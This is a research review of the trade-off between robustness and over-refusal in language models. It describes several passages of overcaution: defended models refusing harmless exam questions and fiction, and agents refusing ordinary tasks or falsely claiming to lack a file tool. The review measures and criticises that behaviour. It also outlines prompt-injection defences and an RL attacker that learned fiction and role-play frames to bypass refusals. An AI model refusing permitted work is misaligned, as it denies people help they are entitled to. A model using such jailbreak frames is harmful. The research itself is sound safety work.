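Developers usually train a defence on a set of attacks and a set of harmless requests. Suppose half of the attacks are framed as fiction, such as a scene in a novel, but only 1% of the harmless requests are. By Bayes' rule, a fictional frame multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by 50. If the chance of an attack is 1% based on the content alone, the frame raises it to about 34%. A cautious model may therefore refuse a novelist's ordinary question, while an attacker can avoid the added suspicion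 by dropping the frame.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other text that the model reads. They tested StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the accompanying data. In the training examples, the attack tends to come late in the prompt, so they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each one. These are the results for MMLU questions.

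| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models treated the second question's late position as a sign of attack. This is a fault only if the user asked that question. A model should ignore even a harmless question if it appears in a document that the user asked it to summarise.

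The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues report that one word common in attacks, such as "override", raises refusals by 40 to 50 points. Their results show a rise of that size only for two filters that screen prompts before the model sees them, and that rise comes from comparing two different sets of prompts. When they removed the trigger words from the same prompts, the rejection rates of five such filters fell by 1 to 30 points. They also name unfamiliar topics as a cause of failure, but their evidence is mostly average accuracy on the two-question test, which can't separate the effect of topic from that of position.

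Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, looked for the cause of over-refusal in the internal activations of three open models. They trained simple classifiers on these activations to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers did this accurately, but they also labelled harmless prompts that merely look dangerous as harmful. If harmful prompts and dangerous-looking harmless ones have similar activations, training a model to refuse the first kind will also make it refuse the second. However, the classifiers may have detected that the model was about to refuse, not that the prompt was harmful, because Zhang and colleagues had excluded any ordinary prompts that the models refused.

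### A defence that learned to distrust fiction

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker is a language model that rewrites harmful requests. It receives no examples of known jailbreaks and learns by reinforcement from the reward

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}},$$

where *S* measures how convincing and specific a harmful answer the rewrite obtains, and *I* measures how well that answer serves the original request. Multiplying the two stops the attacker from earning a reward by turning the request into something harmless. The attacker settled largely on fictional and role-play frames.

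The defender is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first stage of its training uses only harmful requests, with a reward of 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, so a model that refused everything would score well. The second stage adds ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, with helpful answers to imitate.

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender on five attacks that it had not met in training. They used the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful one. The average score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. Training the defender on the output of one known attack instead reduced the average by only 28.6%, which supports letting the attacker find its own methods. But the score fell by only 20% to 28% for an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, and translation into less common languages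 became more effective on one of the two test sets, though its score stayed low.

The defender refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts, but its harmless training examples also came from Alpaca, and everyday instructions seldom look like attacks. It refused far more often on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Type of harmless prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
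| Questions about public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with more than one meaning | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Private details of fictional characters | 16% |
| Harmless settings such as games and fiction | 8% |
| All ten types in the test | 44.4% |

Each type has only 25 prompts, so the figure for figurative language represents six answered prompts. The study does not include an XSTest result for the model before training, but Al Hasan and Biswas report an over-refusal rate of about 4% on XSTest for undefended Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in judging make the comparison rough but are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly in categories that require reasoning.

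Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fiction is partly a strength, since an earlier study found that 98% of jailbreaks collected from the internet involved some kind of pretence. But that figure doesn't show how many requests involving pretence are jailbreaks. If 1,000 people ask for help with fiction and ten of them are attackers, refusing them all blocks ten attacks and 990 legitimate requests. That trade-off might be acceptable for a bank's assistant, but not for a writing tool.

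### Robustness from personality statements

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model's internal activations instead of its prompt. Let *f* be the part of the model that turns a prompt *x* into activations, *g* the part that turns activations into a reply, and *y* the desired reply. The training searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that does the most damage, and then adjusts the model to reply correctly despite it:

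$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where ℓ is the error. In the usual version, *x* is a harmful request and *y* a refusal. This takes thousands of harmful examples, plus about 150,000 ordinary ones to protect the model's other abilities.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (LPA; Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) kept the method but replaced the requests with 66 statements from personality questionnaires. The model learns to agree with desirable statements, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with undesirable ones. It sees no harmful requests during this training. The table compares the two methods on Llama 3 8B.

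| Measure | No defence | LAT | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests made plainly that succeed | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| Attack success, three automated searches for effective wording | 12–27% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, two methods that use another model to rewrite requests | 25–26% | 2–6% | 3–6% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4% | 45.8% | 73.7% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 63.0% | 61.3% | 61.4% |
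| MT-Bench, out of ten | 7.94 | 7.63 | 7.34 |

LPA was about as robust as LAT to the attacks and kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, but its conversation score fell further than LAT's. On six datasets of harmful requests not used in training or the main attack tests, LPA's average error rate was 2.6%, compared with 6.9% for the undefended model. This comparison doesn't establish that LPA generalises better than LAT.

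LPA also failed to prevent over-refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, the LPA model refused 97.3% and the LAT model 99.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured 65% for Llama 3 8B without a defence. GSM8K tests school mathematics, which contains nothing that looks dangerous, so a model can keep its score there while refusing almost every harmless question on a sensitive subject.

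The trade-off is clearer in Llama 2. LAT reduced attack success almost to zero but cut the model's success on ordinary requests from 78% to 13%. LPA did not reduce success on ordinary requests, but it lowered the strongest attack's success rate only from 40% to 34%. Longer LPA training lowered that rate to about 16%, but success on ordinary requests fell to 60%.

A follow-up paper, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable to both methods. On Qwen3-8B, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 53% to 66% with LPA and to 99% with LAT, although attacks succeeded about equally often against both. On Llama 3, Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT before it damaged ordinary performance. The resulting model was less robust than in earlier work, but about as accurate as the one trained with LPA. LAT's loss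 in mathematics therefore depends partly on how long the training continues.

Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on the same statements with the answers shuffled at random. These models eventually resisted attacks too, but lost much of their general ability. So a low attack success rate may mean only that a model is too damaged to give a useful harmful answer.

### Agents that fail before any attack

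An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, for example by listing files, opening one and sending a message. If an agent refuses one step, it can block everything that depends on that step, whereas the user loses only one answer when a model refuses in conversation.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave models with and without defence training 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a test set covering office work, banking, travel and messaging. They added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the results that the agents' tools returned. They also recorded each agent's first action, taken before it saw any tool output. Separately, they measured refusals of 61 harmless technical texts, such as advice on overriding a timeout setting.

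| Model and defence | Valid first action | Finished within ten steps | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |

The failures at the first step can't be reactions to an attack, because the agent had seen only its instructions and the task. SecAlign models refused outright in nearly half the tasks. One wrote that it could not interact with file systems, although it had a tool for this. StruQ models mostly wrote commands that the software could not read, which is a loss of competence rather than excessive caution.

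Li and Zhao describe a cascade in which an agent keeps refusing and retrying until it runs out of steps. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which finished 1% of tasks, but fits Llama 3 with StruQ poorly, since that model finished 80% of tasks despite failing at the first step in 77%. These completion rates may also overstate success, because they apparently count every agent that stopped in time, whether or not its work was right. For every model, the shares of tasks that finished and that ran out of time add up to exactly 100%, which leaves no separate share for tasks that finished with wrong results.

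The defended models were not clearly safer in return. On 289 hostile prompts, Llama 3 refused 82.7% without a defence, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. This test is somewhat unfair to both defences because they train a model to ignore hidden instructions and continue its task, not to refuse. But many of the prompts were disguised harmful requests, so the fine-tuning may have weakened refusals the model had already learned.

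Meta's own version of SecAlign avoided most of the damage. Llama 3.1 8B with this defence made a valid first move in 94.8% of tasks and finished 85.6%, about the same as undefended Llama 3 8B. Training against prompt injection therefore doesn't inevitably cause this loss of competence. Different data or a different way of marking untrusted text may prevent it, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

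### No correlation across models, but a trade-off within one

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship across 21 open models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.032. Some models did show the expected trade-off. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench and answered 0.3% of the harmful ones, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused 0.3% and answered 29.7%. But Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.8% of the harmless prompts and answering 0.2% of the harmful ones, and Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

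This result is compatible with a trade-off within each model. Four invented models illustrate this, where *d′* measures how well each model separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Model | *d′* | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 16% | 16% |
| B | 3 | 16% | 2% |
| C | 3 | 2% | 16% |
| D | 4 | 2% | 2% |

The correlation between the last two columns is zero, even though there is a trade-off between the two failures. B and C are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a developer who made C readier to refuse, without making it better at telling them apart, would turn it into B. Across models, differences in discrimination make the two failures rise and fall together, differences in the threshold for refusing make them move in opposite directions, and the two effects can cancel out.

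The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation across the other 20 models is about −0.40, though with so few models that could still be chance. Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, and harmful compliance is hard to measure. The two language models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356). The audit also did not adapt attacks to each model, so it measured how models handle existing harmful prompts more than their adversarial robustness.

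Across three Llama models, over-refusal fell while harmful compliance rose. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was 11.1% for Llama 3 8B, 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, while harmful compliance was 0.3%, 0.5% and 4.4%, respectively. The rise from 0.3% to 0.5% is within the margin of error, and Llama 3.3 70B is also much larger than the other two models.

Zhang and colleagues provide a better test because they applied several defences to the same models. The table gives average success rates over a range of attacks and average refusal rates on three sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. The values of *d′* are rough estimates made from those averages by counting every failed attack as a refusal. NPO trains a model to avoid harmful replies, while CB and RB alter its internal representations of harmful text.

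| Defence | Llama 3 8B: attacks succeed | Harmless refused | *d′* | Mistral 7B: attacks succeed | Harmless refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 40.3% | 1.3 | 46.1% | 13.5% | 1.2 |
| DPO | 5.2% | 55.9% | 1.5 | 16.9% | 59.7% | 0.7 |
| NPO | 2.6% | 89.8% | 0.7 | 5.3% | 68.3% | 1.1 |
| CB | 7.5% | 45.2% | 1.6 | 9.3% | 37.5% | 1.6 |
| RB | 5.5% | 76.0% | 0.9 | 4.0% | 81.1% | 0.9 |
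| Zhang and colleagues' method | 8.6% | 25.4% | 2.0 | 12.2% | 21.0% | 2.0 |

All four older defences reduced attack success and increased over-refusal on both models. DPO seems mostly to have shifted Llama 3's threshold for refusing. RB made both models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so over-refusal rose more than a shifted threshold would explain. CB improved this ability somewhat, but still made both models refuse more harmless requests.

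### Can a defence avoid the cost?

Zhang and colleagues' method gives less weight in training to harmful examples whose activations resemble those of commonly refused harmless prompts. It also trains the model on refusals that come after the beginning of a harmful answer, so that the model can use more than the wording of the request to decide whether to refuse. On Llama 3, this reduced both attack success and over-refusal. However, over-refusal rose slightly on one of the three sets, and on Qwen2.5-7B the method changed neither measure by much more than a point.

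*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly aims to train a model to correct its own reply after an unsafe start. A model that has learned only to open with a stock refusal looks safe in ordinary tests but never practises this correction. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats over-refusal as a failure to resolve ambiguity. It trains a model to reason about the dangerous reading of a request without letting that reading decide the answer. For the question about Python, the model would consider whether the user means killing a person, see that this reading doesn't fit, and explain how to stop the program.

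No method seems to solve every part of the problem. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The goal was refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce general ability and can still be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three.

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, changed the model's architecture instead of training it against attacks. A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers an output. Cooper and colleagues imposed this on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has combined information from the others. Each such layer updates a token's activations *h* by

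$$F(h) = h + A^{\dagger} g(Ah),$$

where the fixed matrix *A* converts the activations into a set of semantic coordinates, *A*† converts the result back, and *g* is a small network whose weights can't be negative. Strengthening one of these coordinates, such as the severity of a risk, can then never weaken another within that layer. The attention layers stay unconstrained, so the model can still process words such as "not".

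The experiment used T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters that Cooper and colleagues trained to summarise news. The attack replaced up to five tokens in each article and counted as a success if performance fell by more than 10%. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person.

| Version of T5-small | Attack success | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 26.6 |
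| Fine-tuned without the constraint | 63% | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned with the constraint | 19% | 24.2 |

The monotone model was also fine-tuned, so the fair comparison is with the second row. The constraint lowered attack success from 63% to 19%. It also lowered summary quality by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Summary quality was 2.4 points lower than in the original model, where attack success was 69%.

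The gain may be smaller against other attacks. This attack uses gradients to estimate how much each replacement would worsen the model's output, and Cooper and colleagues think that monotone layers weaken those gradients. Damaging replacements might still exist but be harder for this attack to find. A second attack, which added the same short string to every article, barely affected any version, so it couldn't settle whether this happened. The study also didn't test harmful or harmless requests. It shows that a small model can become more robust to altered words with little loss of clean accuracy, but not whether a monotone chatbot would refuse less.

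### Results from recent Claude models

Developers of large commercial models report both kinds of failure in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Both results look like a shift in the model's threshold for refusing requests.

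Claude Opus 5 appears to be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. According to Anthropic, it kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The models compared differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of defence training. They also mostly use plain harmful requests rather than attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external test of prompt injection, but that result alone doesn't show how the model handles harmless requests.

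A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. Claude Fable 5 has filters that pass suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw requests passed to the older model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

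The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* estimates that about 5% of requests are diverted to the older model, and defends the arrangement. It argues that Anthropic would not have released the newer model without filters, so the realistic alternative was to use the older model all the time. This is a good argument for people whose questions rarely trigger the filters, but much weaker for a biologist who pays for the newer model and mostly gets the older one.

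## Does training on noisy text help or harm the other properties?

A developer can make a model more resilient to typos by adding typos to its training prompts while keeping the original answers as targets. A program inserts the errors at random, so this takes much less computation than adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging change. Whether it helps or harms the other kinds of robustness depends on which parts of the text the noise corrupts.

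Noise in the wording of an instruction can act as regularisation, meaning that it stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. A model trained only with the instruction "Classify the sentiment of this review" may depend on that exact phrase. If the phrase appears in many damaged forms, the model has to rely more on the review.

Noise in a core feature removes information that the task needs. Suppose journeys of 35 and 53 minutes are equally common in a set of train questions, and noise swaps the two digits in a share *q* of the questions without changing the target answer. When a question reads "53", the target is the answer for 53 minutes with probability 1 − *q* and the answer for 35 minutes with probability *q*. If *q* is 10%, the model should still give the answer for 53 minutes, 10:33, but with only 90% confidence. If *q* is 50%, the order of the digits gives no information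 about the target, and the model can only guess between the two answers.

### Noise as a penalty on large weights

For a linear model, the regularising effect has an exact form. Suppose that the model predicts *y* as θ·*x*, and that the developer adds independent random noise *e*, with mean zero and variance *s*², to every feature. The average squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta\cdot(x+e))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta\cdot x)^2\big] + s^2\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

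The added term is the ridge regression penalty. In the earlier example with a core and a spurious feature that nearly agree, using only the core feature gave a squared error of 0.01, and splitting the weight equally gave 0.02. With noise, these become 0.01 + *s*² and 0.02 + *s*²/2, so splitting the weight gives the lower error once *s*² exceeds 0.02. Random noise can therefore increase reliance on a spurious feature, as training against ℓ₂ attacks does.

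If the noise affects only the spurious feature, the core-only model always has the lower error, 0.01 compared with 0.02 + *s*²/4. Language models aren't linear, but the example suggests that noise weakens a shortcut only if it disrupts the shortcut more than the core features. For instance, typos would do little to weaken a shortcut based on text length, because they barely change the length.

### Fine-tuning on garbled instructions

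Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, 2025) tested noise training on four open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They garbled the instructions in none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of about 123,000 training examples. They divided the garbled instructions evenly among six kinds of noise: deleting common words such as "the", shuffling words, deleting random words, replacing words, inserting words and adding misspellings. Each kind except the first affected about a quarter of the words in an instruction. They left the accompanying text and the target answer unchanged.

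The table shows scores on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The first figure in each cell is the score with clean instructions, and the second is the score when every instruction was noisy.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Half the instructions noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 66.7 → 54.9 | 66.8 → 50.6 | 67.0 → 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 64.5 → 55.0 | 63.0 → 56.5 | 62.7 → 56.7 |
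| Llama-3.1 70B | 78.3 → 68.1 | 81.8 → 70.1 | 81.2 → 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 82.7 → 68.1 | 83.8 → 70.8 | 83.3 → 70.6 |

Qwen 7B fits the regularisation account best. Fine-tuning on clean instructions made it more sensitive to noise. Fine-tuning on noisy instructions prevented this, but did not make the model more resilient than it was before fine-tuning. For the other three models, noise in training changed both scores by less than a point.

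Alajrami and colleagues also report that training on noisy instructions sometimes improves performance on clean ones. Llama 70B scored 78.6% on MMLU after training with every instruction garbled, compared with 78.1% after clean training. Such gains may be due to chance. Llama 8B's clean scores on Big-Bench Hard showed no clear trend as the share of noisy training instructions rose from none to all (63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2). The results on GSM8K's mathematics problems are even harder to interpret, because every model did much worse with a quarter of the test instructions garbled than with all of them garbled.

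In a separate experiment, Llama 8B did about as well after training on instructions with all their words shuffled as after training on the originals. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that heavy noise pushes a model towards the core meaning of a task. Another possible explanation is that the model learns little from the wording at this stage, since it can often infer the task from the accompanying text and the answer. The main tests also included worked examples, which show the task even when the instruction is garbled.

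Some of the noise changed the meaning of an instruction. One test question was "Which sentence has the correct adjective order". Llama 70B, trained entirely on noisy instructions, handled misspellings and missing common words in questions of this type, but answered wrongly when "following" replaced "correct". The altered question has no clear answer, so this is hardly a failure. Training the model to give the original answer would teach it to ignore the word "correct", and it might then misread a request for the *incorrect* order.

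### Pulling equivalent prompts together and pushing others apart

One way to limit this damage is to train on differences as well as similarities. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, propose a method called CoIPO, which uses three prompts at a time: a clean prompt *P*₁, a noisy version *P*₁′, and a clean prompt *P*₂ from a different task. Let *p*(*P*) be the model's probabilities for each token of the correct answer to *P*₁ when it reads prompt *P*. The loss, summed over the answer's tokens, is

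$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(P_1')\,\|\,p(P_1)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(P_1')\,\|\,p(P_2)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Minimising the loss brings the noisy prompt's output closer to the clean one's and moves it away from the unrelated prompt's.

Yang and colleagues compared CoIPO with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts and with CoIN, an earlier method that aligns a model's internal representations of equivalent prompts. The noise included typos, synonyms and irrelevant additions. They measured average accuracy on five language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

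| Method | Llama 7B, clean | Llama 7B, noisy | Qwen2.5-7B, clean | Qwen2.5-7B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 44.5% | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts | 57.3% | 54.1% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| CoIN | 61.9% | 57.8% | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| CoIPO | 67.0% | 63.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |

In the paper's headline result, CoIPO beats CoIN by an average of 3.64 percentage points. That average includes both clean prompts, where CoIPO leads by about 3.0 points, and noisy ones, where it leads by 3.8. Most of the gain therefore comes from higher accuracy in general, and only about 0.7 points come from losing less accuracy to noise.

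CoIPO also did little harm on types of task not included in its training. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score rose from 70.1% to 74.4%, while its programming score fell from 35.6% to 32.8%. The 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions improved on both.

The second term of the loss does very little to protect sensitivity to meaning. A prompt from another task is easy to tell apart from the original, so a model could satisfy the term by recognising the task and ignoring the details. The loss does not require different outputs for "35 minutes" and "53 minutes". It also does not depend on whether *P*₂ has the same correct answer as *P*₁, so it can push apart two prompts that should both get "yes".

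A better choice for *P*₂ would be a slightly edited version of *P*₁ with a different right answer. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they trained BERT to separate antonym versions of a sentence, which reduced both kinds of failure. However, someone still has to find edits that change the answer.

### Similar scores through different mechanisms

Different kinds of noise can improve a score for different reasons. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) continued training Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, most of it in each language's standard form. They then froze the model, trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of standard text, and tested the classifiers on dialects such as Swiss German and Neapolitan. Neither stage of training had deliberately included these dialects.

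They compared clean text with four kinds of noise. Character noise inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters. Sound-based noise imitates regular differences in pronunciation between related language varieties. Token replacement replaces pieces of words with random ones, and token splitting divides words into unusual pieces without changing their spelling. For token replacement, they capped the noise at 5% and exempted numbers, which limits the loss of information the task needs.

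The table shows the average gain over the original model on nine dialect tasks. The other columns show how closely the gains followed two changes in the model: better prediction of ordinary text, and more similar representations of a standard sentence and its dialect version.

| Training text | Gain on dialects | Correlation with better prediction | Correlation with more similar representations |
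|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.8 points | 0.38 | weak |
| Token splitting | 2.2 points | 0.41 | weak |
| Token replacement | 2.8 points | 0.37 | weak |
| Character noise | 4.3 points | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Sound-based noise | 2.7 points | 0.08 | 0.70 |

Training on clean text alone produced a gain of 2.8 points, so most of the improvement probably came from extra training in the three languages. Only training with character noise did clearly better on average. After it, for example, the model correctly classified the South Tyrolean "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" as a request to set an alarm, which the original model had classified as a restaurant booking.

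Training on character noise did not harm performance on the standard varieties overall. The model's score for labelling the details of requests in standard German fell from 30.8 to 28.6, but training on clean text also lowered it, to 28.7, so the noise was not responsible.

Clean training and sound-based noise produced almost the same average gain, but apparently for different reasons, so they may affect other kinds of robustness differently. A model that represents two spellings of a sentence alike should also answer them alike, so character noise may improve output consistency. Better prediction of ordinary text might help with unfamiliar data but gives less reason to expect consistent answers. Srivastava and Chiang tested neither possibility, and the correlations don't prove that changes in representation or prediction caused the gains. Judging by the reported significance levels, the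 two high correlations each rest on only about 11 data points.

### Steadier scores at the cost of accuracy

Training for stability had a clearer downside in reward models, which score a language model's replies so that developers can train it or choose its best answer. A reward model that responds to wording instead of quality can pass that fault on to the language model. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the examples in an existing benchmark in 28 ways that should not change which of two replies is better, including typos, paraphrases, irrelevant additions and changes of format. In the original mathematics examples, good and bad replies presented their final answers in different formats, and swapping the formats lowered one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

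To make a reward model steadier, Wu and colleagues trained it to give similar scores to a reply *y* and its paraphrase *ỹ*. With *R* as the model's score, *x* as the prompt and *s* as the target score, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2\Big].$$

They set the weight α to 10. The table shows how often each model preferred the better reply.

| Type of example | Original, normal training | Original, with paraphrase term | Altered, normal training | Altered, with paraphrase term |
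|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard conversation | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase term lowered accuracy on the original examples in all four groups and raised it on the altered examples in three. Wu and colleagues argue that the original scores may partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark, so a lower score needn't mean a worse model. In support of this, a language model using the steadier reward model to choose or learn from replies won up to 59% of comparisons against one using the normal reward model, with another language model as judge. Overfitting does not explain the safety results, where accuracy fell on the altered examples too. The training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

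Training for consistency also made the model more resilient to several changes other than paraphrasing. On hard conversations, the accuracy lost to these other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. But none of the 28 alterations reverses which reply is better, so the test can't measure whether the model also became less sensitive to real differences in quality.

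### Does steadiness carry over to new tasks?

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four small and medium-sized models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Each dataset had several human-written prompt phrasings. On average, 54% of the sensitivity to phrasing came from particular combinations of phrasing and question, so no single phrasing was reliably best or worst.

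Different phrasings can also push the same weight in opposite directions during training. This happened for 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B. Sadrieh reduced the conflict by dropping the smallest changes and, for each weight, averaging only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If three phrasings would change a weight by 3, 2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives 1.33, while averaging only the positive changes gives 2.5.

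In the two smallest models, this method roughly halved the variation in a question's score across phrasings. It lowered accuracy somewhat in Llama 1B but not in Qwen3 0.6B, where it had both the highest accuracy and the least variation of any method. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, for which Sadrieh trained only small added matrices. Among the methods that changed only the mix and order of phrasings in training, random shuffling was the most accurate on three of the four models, but it did not reliably reduce the variation.

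A penalty for inconsistent outputs transferred poorly to new kinds of task. It gave the best results of any method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. On new examples from the training tasks, it performed more like the other methods. Sadrieh concludes that the model had learned to be consistent only on the kinds of task it was trained on.

Part of the improvement in steadiness may come from questions that the model now gets wrong in every phrasing. In a sample of six unstable questions, the conflict-reducing method made Llama 1B give the same answer to every phrasing of four, and at least one of those four answers was wrong. The measure of variation leaves out questions that a model gets wrong in every phrasing, so when an unstable question becomes consistently wrong, it drops out and the average usually falls.

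### Agreement that hides a changed fact

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that training for agreement between whole answers can miss an important difference in one part of a long answer. For example, if nine of ten segments stay the same and the tenth changes a patient's diagnosis, the average difference is small.

Their method, S²R², divides the answers to a clean and a noisy prompt into segments at punctuation marks, matches segments with similar internal representations, and measures how far each one has drifted. With *d*ᵤ as the drift of segment *u*, *U* as the number of segments and β as a setting, the loss is

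$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u} d_u + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{u} e^{\beta d_u}.$$

The first part is the average drift. The second approaches the largest drift as β grows, so one badly altered segment can dominate the loss. A separate penalty limits how far training moves the model from its original weights.

The table compares S²R² with SMART, an earlier method that encourages agreement between whole outputs. The figures measure how much a summary's meaning changed when the source text contained noise or paraphrases, so lower is better.

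| Model and test | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.182 | 0.196 |
| BART, XSum news | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| T5, PubMed medical articles | 0.609 | 0.178 |
| Mistral 7B, PubMed | 0.488 | 0.553 |
| BART, trained on CNN/DailyMail, tested on PubMed | 0.333 | 0.187 |
| BART, trained on XSum, tested on CNN/DailyMail | 0.350 | 0.272 |

S²R² did better on datasets it had not trained on, but had no consistent advantage on familiar ones. The large gain for T5 is hard to interpret. With typos in the source, only about 8% of the words in its summaries changed, yet their overlap with the reference summaries changed by 32%. Li and colleagues did not test the segment loss without the weight penalty, so either could explain the better transfer. They describe clean performance as competitive, but report only the change from each model's clean score.

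The experiments don't establish that S²R² preserves facts. They measure meaning with BERTScore, which compares whole texts using a model's internal representations. These representations can miss a changed number, and the segment loss relies on similar comparisons. Checking names, numbers and conclusions directly would be a better test.

### When the most accurate model is the least resilient

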